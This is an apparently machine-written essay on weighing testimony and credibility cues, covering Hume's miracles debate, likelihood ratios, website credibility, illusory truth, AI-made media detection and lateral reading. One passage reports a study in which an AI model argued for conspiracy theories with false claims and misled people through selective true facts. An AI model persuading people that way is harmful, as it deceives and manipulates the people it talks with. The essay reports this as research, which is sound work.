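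Trust in the paper also stays at 0.9, because *a* equals *h*. Adding more tickets would change neither figure, because it would make the event and the corresponding mistake less likely by the same factor.

Now suppose that whoever supplies the number has a motive to name that ticket, perhaps because they hold it, and would name it half the time when not reporting honestly. The claim and the printed words are the same as before, but with *a* at 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the credence is 0.00000095 / 0.0500009, or about 0.00002. Trust also falls, from 0.9 to about 0.00002.

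Price described a group of people who bet that a certain number will come up first in a lottery. If someone who knows about the bet reports that number, the group will hesitate to believe it, even if that person has no stake in the bet. They would believe a stranger who had never heard of the bet. Similarly, people would immediately believe a report that number 1500 came up first but would doubt a report of number 1. The two are equally likely, but someone inventing a result for effect would be more likely to choose 1.

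Price's most useful example is a man who says that while passing through London's Guildhall during a draw, he heard his age, the day of the month and the year come up together. Price would hardly believe him. But if the man mentioned only the numbers, and his listeners spotted the coincidence themselves, Price thought they should believe him as readily as if there were no coincidence. A hearer can apply this to other reports by asking whether the source knew what made the story striking.

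### Earman's attack and Millican's defence

Earman argues that Hume's maxim is empty. Once the witness has spoken, he says, the probability that the testimony is false is just the probability, given the testimony, that the event did not happen. The maxim then requires that

P(event | testimony) > P(no event | testimony)

Since the two sides add up to 1, Hume's advice on this reading is to believe in a miracle only if the testimony raises its probability above 0.5. This doesn't help anyone decide whether the testimony does so. George Campbell had made the same complaint in 1762, calling the maxim "a most certain truth" but an insignificant one.

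Earman also thinks that Hume gave well-supported laws of nature a probability of 1, which would give any exception a probability of 0 and make all testimony for it worthless. He points out that physicists spend a lot of money looking for proton decay, which nobody has ever observed. The search would make no sense if past experience had reduced the probability of decay to 0.

In *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, Millican replies that Hume held neither view. Hume wrote in a 1761 letter that proofs from experience come in degrees and that a stronger one can overcome a weaker one. Earman quoted the letter but left out that part. Millican also notes that the maxim concerns testimony "of such a kind", and that Hume wanted to assess the testimony apart from what it reported before weighing it against the event. Millican's reading fits Hume's wording better than Earman's does, and it gives the maxim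 some content.

To see how, let *f* be the chance that testimony of a certain kind is false, and *m* the prior probability of the event. If *f* is the same whatever the testimony reports, the chance that the event happens and the witness reports it is m(1 − f). The chance that it does not happen and the witness reports it anyway is (1 − m)f. A true report is more likely than a false one when

m(1 − f) > (1 − m)f

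Adding *mf* to both sides leaves m > f, which is Hume's maxim. The maxim gives the right answer in Millican's example of a test that is right 99.9% of the time, for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. In a billion people, 999 with the condition would test positive, along with 999,999 without it, so someone who tests positive has a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. Many people would guess that the chance was very high. Millican credits Hume with identifying the error of ignoring how rare a thing is two centuries before psychologists did.

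Millican nevertheless concludes that the maxim is wrong. In 1967 Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, won the Grand National, a British horse race, after a pile-up at the twenty-third fence stopped all the leaders. Even if one in twenty of the BBC's racing announcements contained a mistake, mistakes would be far more common than races like that one. Under Hume's maxim, listeners should have rejected the announcement, yet they were right to believe it, because a careless announcer would almost never name Foinavon by mistake. Hume compared the probability of the event with the probability of any false report, but he needed to compare it with the probability of a false report of that same event. Errors also aren't equally likely in both directions. Millican remarks that someone looking across a foggy Scottish loch may be much more likely to mistake a log for a monster than a monster for a log.

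His revised maxim is that testimony can establish an improbable event only if a false report of that particular event would be less probable than the event itself. In Bovens and Hartmann's terms, (1 − r)a must be less than *h*. The report of the randomly chosen lottery number meets this condition, because the chance of a false report of that number is one in ten million and the chance of the number winning is one in a million. The claim with a prior of 0.01 fails, since the chance of a false report was 0.05.

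By this point the two sides nearly agree. Earman himself shows how Hume could have argued using the chance of a false report. Suppose a miracle has a prior probability of one in a hundred million, and a believer who saw it would almost certainly report it. The report then makes the miracle more likely than not only if the chance that a believer would report it when it hadn't happened is below about one in a hundred million. Self-deception and pious fraud are surely more common than that. Earman says this argument needs only Price's concession about motives to deceive.

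He denies that it settles every case, because the chance of a false report depends on which witnesses one counts. Religious enthusiasts in general may often report miracles that never happened, but people determined to keep false miracles out of their religion's records might rarely report them. Probability theory does not determine which group a particular witness belongs to. Anna has the same difficulty. She could count her acquaintance among parents, people who post about medicine, or people who have posted false claims before, and she would get a different *a* from each group.

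### Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?

Hume's defenders sometimes reduce his maxim to the slogan that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. Earman replies that this was already a platitude in the eighteenth century. Peter Annet, a critic of Christianity, had written that an extraordinary history "should have more than common proof", and defenders of miracles agreed that such claims needed very strong evidence.

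The lottery example shows in what sense the slogan is true. A number printed in a newspaper is ordinary evidence, yet it can raise a credence from one in a million to 0.9, because its likelihood ratio is about nine million. When the person supplying the number has a motive to name that ticket, the same printed number has a ratio of 19. So the slogan is correct if "extraordinary evidence" means evidence with an extraordinarily high likelihood ratio, but wrong if it means evidence that looks impressive or a larger quantity of evidence than usual. A sworn and detailed statement may have a low ratio if people who are wrong about such things also tend to swear to them and supply details.

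The odds form also replaces "extraordinary" with a number. A claim with a prior of one in a million needs a likelihood ratio of about a million to become as likely as not, and about 19 million to reach 0.95. The car owner would sell at a credence of 0.83, or odds of 5 to 1. Had his prior been 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, he would have needed a ratio of 495. If the report he read had a ratio of 19, further checks that did not draw on the same report would have to supply another factor of about 26.

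Hume quotes a Roman saying, "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato", and Earman distinguishes two possible meanings. It could mean that for any witness who sometimes lies or errs, some story is too improbable to believe on that witness's word. This is correct for reports like those of the coloured balls, where the chance of a false report stays the same as the event becomes rarer. It could also mean that some stories are so improbable that no possible witness could make them credible. This is false for any story with a prior probability above zero.

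With *a* at 0.5, however, a source must have a 98% chance of being reliable to raise a claim with a prior of 0.01 to even odds. For a prior of one in a million, the chance must be 99.9998%, and it is doubtful that anyone could know a person to be that reliable. A low *a* is much easier to find, as the lottery report shows. When a claim is very improbable, it therefore usually helps more to ask whether this source would have said the same thing if the claim were false than to ask how trustworthy the source is in general.

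### When an improbable claim discredits its source

The philosopher Robert Fogelin defended Hume by describing what he called a reverse method. If a normally reliable source reports that George W. Bush has walked a tightrope over his swimming pool, most people will doubt the source instead of believing the story. Fogelin thought the story's extreme improbability alone justified that doubt. He also described Henry, who tells his friends that he met Woody Allen in a bookshop, sat beside Desmond Tutu on a flight and was once stuck in a lift with Cindy Crawford. Each story is believable, but together they make his friends think he is lying.

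Lydia McGrew, in *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, replies that a report can make people doubt its source and still support what it says. She gives Henry a 1% chance of having had a particular encounter and, independently, a 1% chance of being an extravagant liar. If he is honest and the encounter did not happen, he will not tell the story. Otherwise he tells it with a chance of 0.8. Before he speaks, the most likely possibility by far, at 98%, is that he is honest and met nobody. The story rules that out, and the credence that he met the celebrity and the credence that he is a liar both rise from 1% to about 50%. (They can add up to slightly more than 100% because a liar may also have met someone famous.)

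Henry's later stories count against him because each is evidence only for the encounter it describes, but all of them are evidence that he is a liar. McGrew concludes that Henry's case gives no reason to dismiss a single report of a single event, however improbable. It is reasonable to disbelieve the tightrope story if its likelihood ratio is too small to overcome its prior probability, and Fogelin would have to estimate both.

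In a later paper, *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability* (2025), McGrew argues that an improbable report should not lower a witness's credibility if the outcome was improbable only because it was so specific, as in a fair lottery. This agrees with the comparison between *a* and *h*, since a witness making a random mistake is as unlikely to name that outcome as the draw is to produce it. But an unreliable source may be far more likely to claim that vaccines cause autism, or that a dead man has revived, than the claim is to be true, so a source who makes such a claim should lose credibility.

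McGrew finds that testimony can give substantial support to what it reports even when it lowers trust in its source. The claim with a prior of 0.01 became sixteen times as probable, although trust in the source fell from 0.9 to 0.15. A hearer who dismissed the report as soon as the source looked doubtful would lose that information. Doing so might also be unfair to the source, since a second witness who agrees independently can restore some of the first witness's lost credibility.

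## Signs that look like credibility and signs that are

Suppose the post that Anna saw links to an institute's website. The site looks professional, its address ends in .org, and its article on vaccines and autism has forty footnotes. Like a report, each of these features has a likelihood ratio, so Anna can ask how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones.

Some invented numbers show how much likelihood ratios can differ. If 90% of web pages that make true medical claims look professional, and 80% of those that make false ones do too, a professional look has a ratio of about 1.1 and would raise Anna's credence from 0.02 to 0.022. If 30% of pages with true claims come from publishers that openly correct their mistakes, but only 3% of pages with false claims do, a record of corrections has a ratio of 10 and would raise her credence from 0.02 to 0.17. The professional look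 is a surface cue, a feature that makes a claim look credible but is about as easy to produce for a false claim as for a true one. The correction record is a diagnostic cue because it occurs much more often with true claims.

The absence of a cue can change the odds by a different amount than its presence does. In the same example, 10% of pages with true claims look amateurish, compared with 20% of pages with false claims, so an amateurish look halves the odds that a claim is true. It can therefore be a mild warning, even though a polished look is only weak evidence for the claim.

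Anna will rarely know such percentages, but she can often guess how hard it would be for someone with a false claim to produce the same feature. This idea comes from the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a signal is informative when it is easier to produce for people who have the quality it stands for. A scientist who has run an experiment already has the data and can post them in an afternoon, while someone who never ran it has to invent data that will survive inspection. Both can get a .org address equally easily, so the address doesn't help Anna tell them apart.

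Anna should also avoid counting related cues as independent evidence. A good web designer or an AI model can supply the layout, the sober name and the tidy footnotes together, so seeing all three is not much better evidence than seeing one.

### What people notice about a website

In *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?*, Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues (2002) had 2,684 people each judge two live websites on a similar topic, drawn from a set of 100. Of the 2,440 comments people wrote about the sites' credibility, 46.1% mentioned the look of the site, 8.8% mentioned who ran it, and fewer than 1% mentioned a privacy policy, although people in a national poll that year had called such policies vital. No one mentioned whether a site corrected false information. Fifteen experts in health and finance, who judged sites in their own fields, cared much less about appearance and more about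 the quality of the information.

The comments show what people noticed and chose to write down, which may differ from what changed their minds. A professional look may also have meant more in 2002, when it took more money and skill to produce. But even then, the *Stanford Guidelines for Web Credibility* (Fogg, 2002) advised site owners to limit advertising and remove typing errors and broken links, which a fraudulent company can do as well as an honest one.

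Two decades later, many students still judged sites this way. *Measuring what matters* describes an American biology class whose students had to decide whether a website was a reliable source on climate change. One site belonged to Friends of Science, which has a .org address, references to scientific studies and staff with advanced degrees. It also receives money from the fossil fuel industry and argues that humans are not responsible for climate change. The students could search for anything, but 93% of their 109 answers showed no sign of lateral reading, which is what professional fact-checkers do first. More than half of the answers relied on at least two weak cues, such as the site's appearance and address.

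The students also had to choose which of two sources was the better starting point for research. In one version, the choice was between a Wikipedia article with over 200 linked references and a personal page on Duke University's website, where someone had posted a National Rifle Association leaflet about gun control "myths". Before taking lessons on the subject, 92% of the students chose answers that treated a university address as a sign of reliability. The leaflet's presence on Duke's website did not mean that anyone at Duke had checked it.

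### Why familiar claims seem truer

Repetition alone can make a claim seem more credible, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, people read some statements and later rate the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combines 182 such studies, with 31,184 participants in total. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated above a new one about 60% of the time, rather than 50%. The effect was smaller for news headlines, at 0.17 standard deviations.

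Repetition helped false statements about as much as true ones (0.33 and 0.46, a difference small enough to be chance). *Illusory implications* describes the usual explanation, that people find a repeated statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth. Outside the laboratory, ease may have some connection with truth, because people repeat many true things. But a claim can become familiar because one advertiser paid to show it a hundred times.

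Judging whether a statement is true when you first see it seems to reduce the effect of repetition. The effect was 0.10, possibly zero, when participants did this, compared with 0.47 when they just read or listened. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found the same with advertising claims, which seemed truer after repetition unless people had focused on whether the claims were accurate. Ye and colleagues caution that this protection seems to wear off after about two days. Telling people beforehand that some statements might be false made no reliable difference. If the vaccine claim seems more plausible to Anna the fifth time she sees it, she should check whether she has learned anything new since the first.

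### When good writing stopped being expensive

A well-written letter used to show that its writer had put effort into it. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the value of this signal on Freelancer.com, where programmers bid for jobs with a short application and a price. They scored how closely each application addressed the job. Before language models were widely used, an application that was one standard deviation more tailored raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring was a useful signal to employers because it took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully.

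After language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for a tailored application, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would succeed. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had taken less effort. Galdin and Silbert estimated that if employers could learn nothing about ability from applications, they would hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

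Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform in *Signaling in the Age of AI* and found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52% after the AI tool became available. Employers began to rely more on work histories, which are harder to fake than a letter but not necessarily informative. Galdin and Silbert estimated that everything else employers could see about a worker, including reputation on the platform, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. A useful cue has to be both hard to fake and strongly related to what one wants to know.

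### Telling AI-made media from the real thing

Photographs, voices and videos used to be hard to fake as well. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made material from human work. Seventeen of the studies cast doubt on whether people could do better than chance, and six concluded that they could. People did best with voices and worst with text. Reviewers of personal statements and academic papers often thought the AI-written ones were better.

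Ramos's method may make people look somewhat worse at recognising AI-written text than they are. It counts judges rather than judgments, so a study with only two judges cannot show that they beat chance, however accurate they are. In one such study, two people who assess applications to a physical therapy programme identified AI-written statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites similar evidence that people who use language models daily for writing are good at recognising AI-written non-fiction. For most readers, though, accuracy was 50–52% across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and training in another study raised it only to about 55%.

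Alertness also matters. In a small study in Ramos's review, 21 women chatted with either a person or an AI model. They identified their partner correctly 85% of the time when they knew it might be an AI, but only 52% when they did not.

A familiar voice is no longer good proof of who is speaking. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the original belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised the clone as AI-made only about 60% of the time. Scammers have exploited this. Cloned voices do not sound more human than real ones, according to Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, but AI-made faces can look more human than real faces. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now*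 (2026) cites an experiment in which people found AI-made faces more trustworthy than real ones, so a friendly profile picture is very weak evidence of credibility.

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second videos of people speaking in public. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real clips and caught 52.6% of the AI-made ones, so with equal numbers of each they would be right about 64% of the time. Shykula and colleagues call the 52.6% barely above chance, but someone guessing at random would also have got half of the real clips wrong. The volunteers mistook 47.4% of the fakes for real, so their verdict of "real" had a likelihood ratio of 76.0 / 47.4, or about 1.6, which makes it only weak evidence that a clip is real.

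The figure also depends on which software made the clip. Volunteers caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that LTX 2.3 had made from a still image of a real speaker. They also called 24.0% of genuine clips fake, so they could barely tell the LTX clips from real ones. Longer clips with sound may be easier to judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that fakes combining video, sound and text seem easier to spot than fakes using text or sound alone.

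People often don't know how bad they are at spotting fakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests this is because they remember the fakes they caught and never hear about the ones that fooled them.

Software now detects AI-written text much better than people do. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of texts that AI had written entirely, and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 English texts by people. In a smaller sample, it caught about 79% of texts in which AI had written up or polished a person's own ideas. Readers can therefore often find out whether AI wrote a text, but this may not tell them whether the text is true, since a doctor might use AI to write an accurate leaflet about vaccines. Origin matters more when a claim depends on somebody having been there,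 as with a restaurant review or a video of an accident.

### Applying the test

The table gives rough judgments of eleven common cues. Most are easy to fake, and their value depends on something that the reader or someone else has to check.

| Cue | What it takes to fake | When it is worth something |
|---|---|---|
| Site design | A template or an AI model | Rarely, though a sloppy site is a mild warning |
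| Official-sounding name | Thinking of one | When the reader finds out who runs the organisation |
| Web domain | A small fee for .org | When only certain bodies can use it, as with .gov, and then only as proof of who published the page |
| Footnotes | Copying or inventing references | When the reader opens them and they support the claim |
| Fluent prose | An AI model | Hardly ever now |
| Confident manner | Nothing | When the speaker would lose something by being wrong |
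| Follower count | Buying or running fake accounts | When the followers include people who know the subject |
| Familiar voice | A recording and cloning software | When the person confirms the message in another way |
| Correction record | Admitting to real mistakes, usually for years | When the corrections are specific and concern things that matter |
| Named authors | Inventing a name | When the name belongs to a real person who stands by the work |
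| Data that can be inspected | Inventing numbers that survive scrutiny | When someone competent, with no stake in the result, has inspected them |

Footnotes become useful evidence of an article's credibility when a reader checks them. Forty references look the same whether or not they support the article, and someone who invents references is counting on nobody to open them. If a reader picks three at random and all three match the article's description of them, the article has passed a check that a careless or dishonest author could not easily pass. But an author can still quote real studies accurately and leave out all those that found the opposite.

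Published corrections are a good sign of credibility because admitting mistakes is embarrassing. A publisher that has printed none in several years is much more likely to have left mistakes unacknowledged than to have made none. But a long list of corrections may also mean that the publisher makes many mistakes, so it also matters how serious they were and who found them.

A large follower count makes an account look good, but it is easy to inflate. In a study of 565 people that Ramos reviewed, participants could not generally tell automated social media accounts from human ones, so looking through a list of followers may not reveal how many are people.

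### Is a convincing argument evidence?

An argument's persuasiveness can mislead, though it ought to be a better cue than a website's design because true claims should have better arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI model that argued for or against it. Nearly all of the theories were false. In the second experiment, which used the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. The difference in size between the two effects was small enough to be chance.

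Participants in that experiment thought the arguments for the conspiracies were slightly stronger than the arguments against them, although about 23% of the checkable claims for the conspiracies were false, compared with 4.5% of those against. One participant began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. That confidence rose to 99% after the participant talked to the model, then fell to 10% after a second conversation that corrected the model's false claims.

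In the next experiment, researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the conspiracies by only 4.6 points, but still lowered it by 11.0 when arguing against them. The rise was smaller partly because the model sometimes refused to promote a theory, or ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. A persuasive argument is therefore better evidence if the person making it has to stick to the truth. But the model could still mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Few readers could tell when it did this.

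Very large changes of mind were a somewhat better guide. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points in the direction argued, compared with 7% of those who heard the case in favour. But Costello and colleagues only noticed this after the experiment, and a ratio of about 2.3 is modest.

In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the writer Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and finding him obviously right. The rebuttals then seemed obviously right, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He broke this cycle by reading other unorthodox historians. Each seemed to have proved his case, but their theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and should accept what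 professors of archaeology say.

His reasoning follows from the likelihood ratio. If a person finds 90% of true arguments on a subject convincing and 90% of false ones too, the ratio is 1, and being convinced should not change their credence. If they find only 60% of false arguments convincing, the ratio is 1.5, and being convinced would raise a credence of 0.02 only to 0.03. Reading several incompatible theories is a good way to estimate how often false arguments convince them, because at most one of the theories can be true.

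Alexander goes too far when he says that he would not admit even the slightest possibility that a new argument about the Bronze Age was right. By his own reasoning he should keep his prior, which need not be 0. He also applies the policy only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. Otherwise he mostly trusts his own reasoning.

The policy also protects false beliefs. Someone who grew up among astrologers and ignores every argument that sounds strange will go on believing in astrology. Alexander accepts this. He thinks people who take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover when something basic and unquestioned is wrong. Everyone else needs something outside the argument to correct them, such as specialists changing their minds or a prediction failing.

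In *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, the philosopher Jeremy Fantl argues that failing to find a flaw in an argument is weak evidence that the argument is sound if you would probably have missed the flaw anyway. Someone who has never studied probability should not be impressed that a statistical argument for psychic powers looks sound to them. Similarly, most people can fail to find the mistake in a proof that 1 equals 0 and remain certain that there is one. But someone who knows the methods an argument uses would probably notice a mistake, so for them its apparent soundness is much better evidence. An author can put readers in that position by teaching them the background and presenting the other side's case well.

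Fantl says that people who know an argument is misleading should not be open-minded about it, but people who wrongly believe they know this will follow the same advice. Anna can reduce her risk of making this mistake by asking why she holds her existing belief. If she has good reason to trust the large studies of vaccine safety, an argument about immune chemistry that she cannot follow should hardly change her belief. If she believes vaccines are safe only because her friends do, she has less reason to reject the argument.

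A bad argument can be informative too. In a 2019 post on Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that people should compare an argument with what they expected from the person making it. When a brilliant friend defends a view with a mediocre argument, the listener should become less inclined to believe the view, because the friend would have used a better argument if there were one.

Suppose a friend who debates well would find a strong argument for a view 80% of the time if the view were true and 30% of the time if it were false. A weak argument from this friend then has a likelihood ratio of 20 / 70, or 0.29, and lowers a credence of 0.5 to 0.22. If a poor debater would find a strong argument 20% of the time if the view were true and 15% of the time if it were false, a weak argument from them has a ratio of 80 / 85, or 0.94, and barely changes the credence.

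Caplan's own example was a clever friend who kept sending him links about social justice on Twitter. One reader, Peter Gerdes, replied that people hardly ever make the best case they can, least of all on social media, where they post largely to show whose side they are on. Another pointed out that the rule tempts people to seek out foolish opponents and feel confirmed. That would be a misuse of the rule, since a foolish opponent's bad argument has a ratio close to 1. The rule works best when an able advocate has had the time, information and motive to make the best possible case. If a company faces a serious accusation and its lawyers spend a month preparing a reply that never addresses the main charge, the omission is good evidence that they had no answer.

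## Finding out who is behind a claim

Anna cannot learn from the institute's website whether to trust the people who run it, because they chose everything on it. She has to find out what others say about them. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, studied how well different people do this. (Sarah McGrew is an education researcher, not the philosopher Lydia McGrew who wrote about Henry's celebrity stories.)

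In one study, researchers watched 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year students at Stanford University judge live websites. The participants could search for anything they liked and said what they were thinking as they worked.

One task was to judge two articles about bullying in schools. The first came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The second came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of perhaps 200 to 500 people who broke away in 2002 because the Academy supported adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers thought the Academy was more reliable. Five of the ten historians would not commit to either, and 60% of the students chose the College.

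Another task used an article on minimumwage.com that argued higher wages would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. The site names the Employment Policies Institute as its parent and describes it as a nonprofit research organisation. Berman and Company, a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, created both, but neither discloses this. Participants had five minutes, and those who had not reached the institute's site by then got a hint and up to three more minutes.

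In the last of the three main tasks, participants had to find out who paid the million-dollar legal bill of nine schoolchildren who sued California over job protection for teachers. The answer was David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur. To get full marks, participants had to confirm this in a second source.

| Result | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score for judging the College, out of 2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.16 |
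| Average score for judging the Academy, out of 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Average time before leaving the College's page, among those who left | 32 s | 88 s | 100 s |
| Found the public relations firm | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 25 |
| Average time to find the firm, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |
| Average score for finding who paid the legal bill, out of 4 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
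| Average time to find who paid | 2 min 8 s | 2 min 1 s | 1 min 42 s |

The fact-checkers did well mainly because they read laterally. One of them looked at the minimum wage article for six seconds, then opened the page about the site and the institute's own description of itself, which she called "profoundly not helpful". About half a minute into the task, she searched for the institute's name. She skipped the first four results and opened a SourceWatch entry, which described the institute as a front group for a public relations firm and quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited it and seen no sign of an office. She followed the citation to a radio story to confirm the quotation. The check took a little over two minutes, and she had hardly read the article.

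Fact-checkers also read the addresses and short descriptions on the results page, and sometimes on the second and third pages, before clicking on a result. Wineburg and McGrew call this click restraint. It made the fact-checkers slightly slower than the students at finding out who paid the legal bill, but they chose better sources. One student found Welch's name in 34 seconds on a site that a teachers' union had set up to fight the lawsuit. The name was correct, but he looked no further, so he would not have caught a mistake.

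The historians' skill as readers sometimes got in their way. Seven of the ten took the references under the College's bullying article as a sign of quality, though one of the ten references was to an online dictionary and two were to Yahoo News blogs. One historian spent nearly three of his five minutes studying a court filing that never mentioned Welch. Another typed "minimum wage.com" into a search engine without quotation marks and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Two historians worked much like the fact-checkers and did well.

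With so few participants, the size of these differences is uncertain. Wineburg and McGrew chose sites that varied in how openly they revealed their agendas, but they acknowledge that a different set of sites might have given different results. The fact-checkers also already knew which news outlets and reference sites to trust, so someone without that knowledge could learn less from opening just as many tabs.

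### What it is worth to know the backer

Restaurant industry lobbyists would publish the same article about the minimum wage whether or not it was true, so the article is weak evidence, though the industry may still be right. Say a reader starts with a credence of 0.5 that higher wages would cost jobs. If she thinks the site has a 0.8 chance of being reliable, and that an unreliable site would make this claim half the time, the article should raise her credence to 0.9. When she learns that lobbyists are behind the site, she might lower the chance that it is reliable to 0.1 and raise the chance that an unreliable site would make the claim to 0.95. Her credence should then be about 0.53. Learning who is behind the article removes most of its weight as evidence but gives her no reason to believe the opposite.

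Former supporters can be especially informative about an organisation. The International Life Sciences Institute describes itself as a nonprofit that provides science to improve health, but Andrews (2022) notes in *It doesn't take long to learn how to spot misinformation online* that large food companies back it. According to Education Week (2023), the chocolate maker Mars left because it did not want to take part in "advocacy-led studies", and Coca-Cola left in 2021. Neither fact appears on the institute's website. A sweet manufacturer has much less reason to accuse the institute of bias than a campaigner against sugar, who might do so whatever the institute did.

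### Why checklists mislead

Many schools and libraries teach people to examine the page itself. The best-known checklist, the CRAAP test, covers a page's currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. According to *SIFT*, a short history of a rival method, critics of the test trace it to the criteria librarians use to choose what to add to a collection. Librarians usually choose among works that a publisher has already vetted, but a website can go online without anyone vetting it.

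The Employment Policies Institute would pass many of these tests. It has a .org address, charitable status and a page explaining its mission, and its site minimumwage.com links to respected newspapers and lists research reports. Wineburg and McGrew suspect that checklists make students easier to deceive, because checklists direct attention to the features a site's owner can most easily control.

Checklists can also lead people to reject good sources. A lesson in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, by Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, uses the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for money. Students who leave the site find that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, rates the foundation as highly cost-effective. The next example is a tweet by Joseph Mercola, a physician with over 280,000 followers. A search shows that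 he sells supplements and that the US Food and Drug Administration warned his company three times about illegal claims for its products.

The checklists ask some of the right questions, such as who wrote a page and why. A reader who leaves the page to answer them is reading laterally.

### Four moves

Mike Caulfield, who taught digital literacy at Washington State University Vancouver, turned the fact-checkers' habits into a routine anyone can follow. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield (2019) explains that the letters stand for stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims to their original context. Caulfield (2019) says in *Introducing SIFT, a Four Moves Acronym* that lateral reading underlies at least two of the moves.

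Stopping means asking, before reading on or sharing, whether the reader knows the site and its reputation. It also means pausing again if the search has drifted into side issues. How much checking is needed depends on the purpose. Someone reposting an article may only need to know that the publication is reputable, while someone writing about the subject may have to verify individual claims in it.

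Investigating the source should take about a minute. Anna could search for the institute's name in quotation marks with a word such as "funding", and read the descriptions of the results before opening any. If Wikipedia has an article on the institute, its references may lead her to newspaper investigations. One fact-checker learned about the College of Pediatricians this way after eight seconds on its site. Caulfield's examples are an economics article by a Nobel laureate and a dairy industry video on the benefits of milk. The laureate may be wrong and the dairy industry right, but a reader should know who is behind each one before starting it.

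Often the source hardly matters, because the reader only wants to know whether the claim is true. Caulfield imagines an article from a "Save the Koalas Foundation" announcing that koalas are extinct. Instead of researching the foundation, a reader can look for better coverage, since their extinction would be news everywhere. Anna might skip the institute and look up what specialists in vaccine safety have concluded. She would need to watch for outlets that copied one another, and for searches that lead to more pages like the one she started from.

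The last step is to trace the claim to its original source. This matters most when a post relies on other material, such as a study, a speech or a photograph, because whoever wrote the post may have misread the original or left part of it out.

### Following a claim to its first document

Suppose a friend shares a photograph of a page from *Our Virginia: Past and Present*, a history textbook for nine- and ten-year-olds. The page says that thousands of African Americans, including two Black battalions under General Stonewall Jackson, fought for the Confederacy, the slaveholding side in the American Civil War. The claim looks credible because the photograph is genuine and the source is a schoolbook.

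A search for the title would turn up an October 2010 *Washington Post* story in which the book's author, Joy Masoff, said she had done her research on the internet. One of her sources was the website of the Sons of Confederate Veterans, a group that describes its purpose as honouring Confederate soldiers and preserving Southern culture. The group would gladly repeat such a claim whether or not it was true, so the next step is to look for a document from the time.

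Wineburg and McGrew, who recount the case, write that only one Confederate document deals with drafting Black soldiers. The Confederate leadership issued that document, General Orders No. 14, on March 23, 1865, seventeen days before General Lee surrendered. It was a desperate, last-minute plan to recruit soldiers, and so controversial that it came with a disclaimer about not changing the relation between slaves and their owners. The order cannot support the claim that thousands of Black soldiers fought under Jackson, because he died on May 10, 1863, more than 22 months before it was issued.

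The dates revealed the problem with this claim, but in other cases the wording may reveal it. Francis Collins, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health, complained that the College of Pediatricians had "pulled language out of context" from one of his books to support its views on homosexuality. A reader who confirmed only that the book contained the words would have missed this. Readers need to see the sentences around a quotation to know what its author meant.

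When a claim includes a number, the reader needs to find out what was counted. For example, the campaign group MoveOn tweeted that two in three gun owners would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported background checks. To judge this claim, a reader would find the poll and check who paid for it, which gun owners took part and exactly what they were asked, since "more likely to vote for" might overstate their answers.

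### Photographs and video

A false caption can make a real photograph misleading. The quickest check is a reverse image search, in which the reader uploads the picture to look for other copies online. The reader then looks for the earliest copy, or for one captioned by a news agency or named photographer. If a picture was online before the event it supposedly shows, the caption is wrong. The caption may still be wrong if the earliest copy found is from after the event, since the search engine may have missed an older one.

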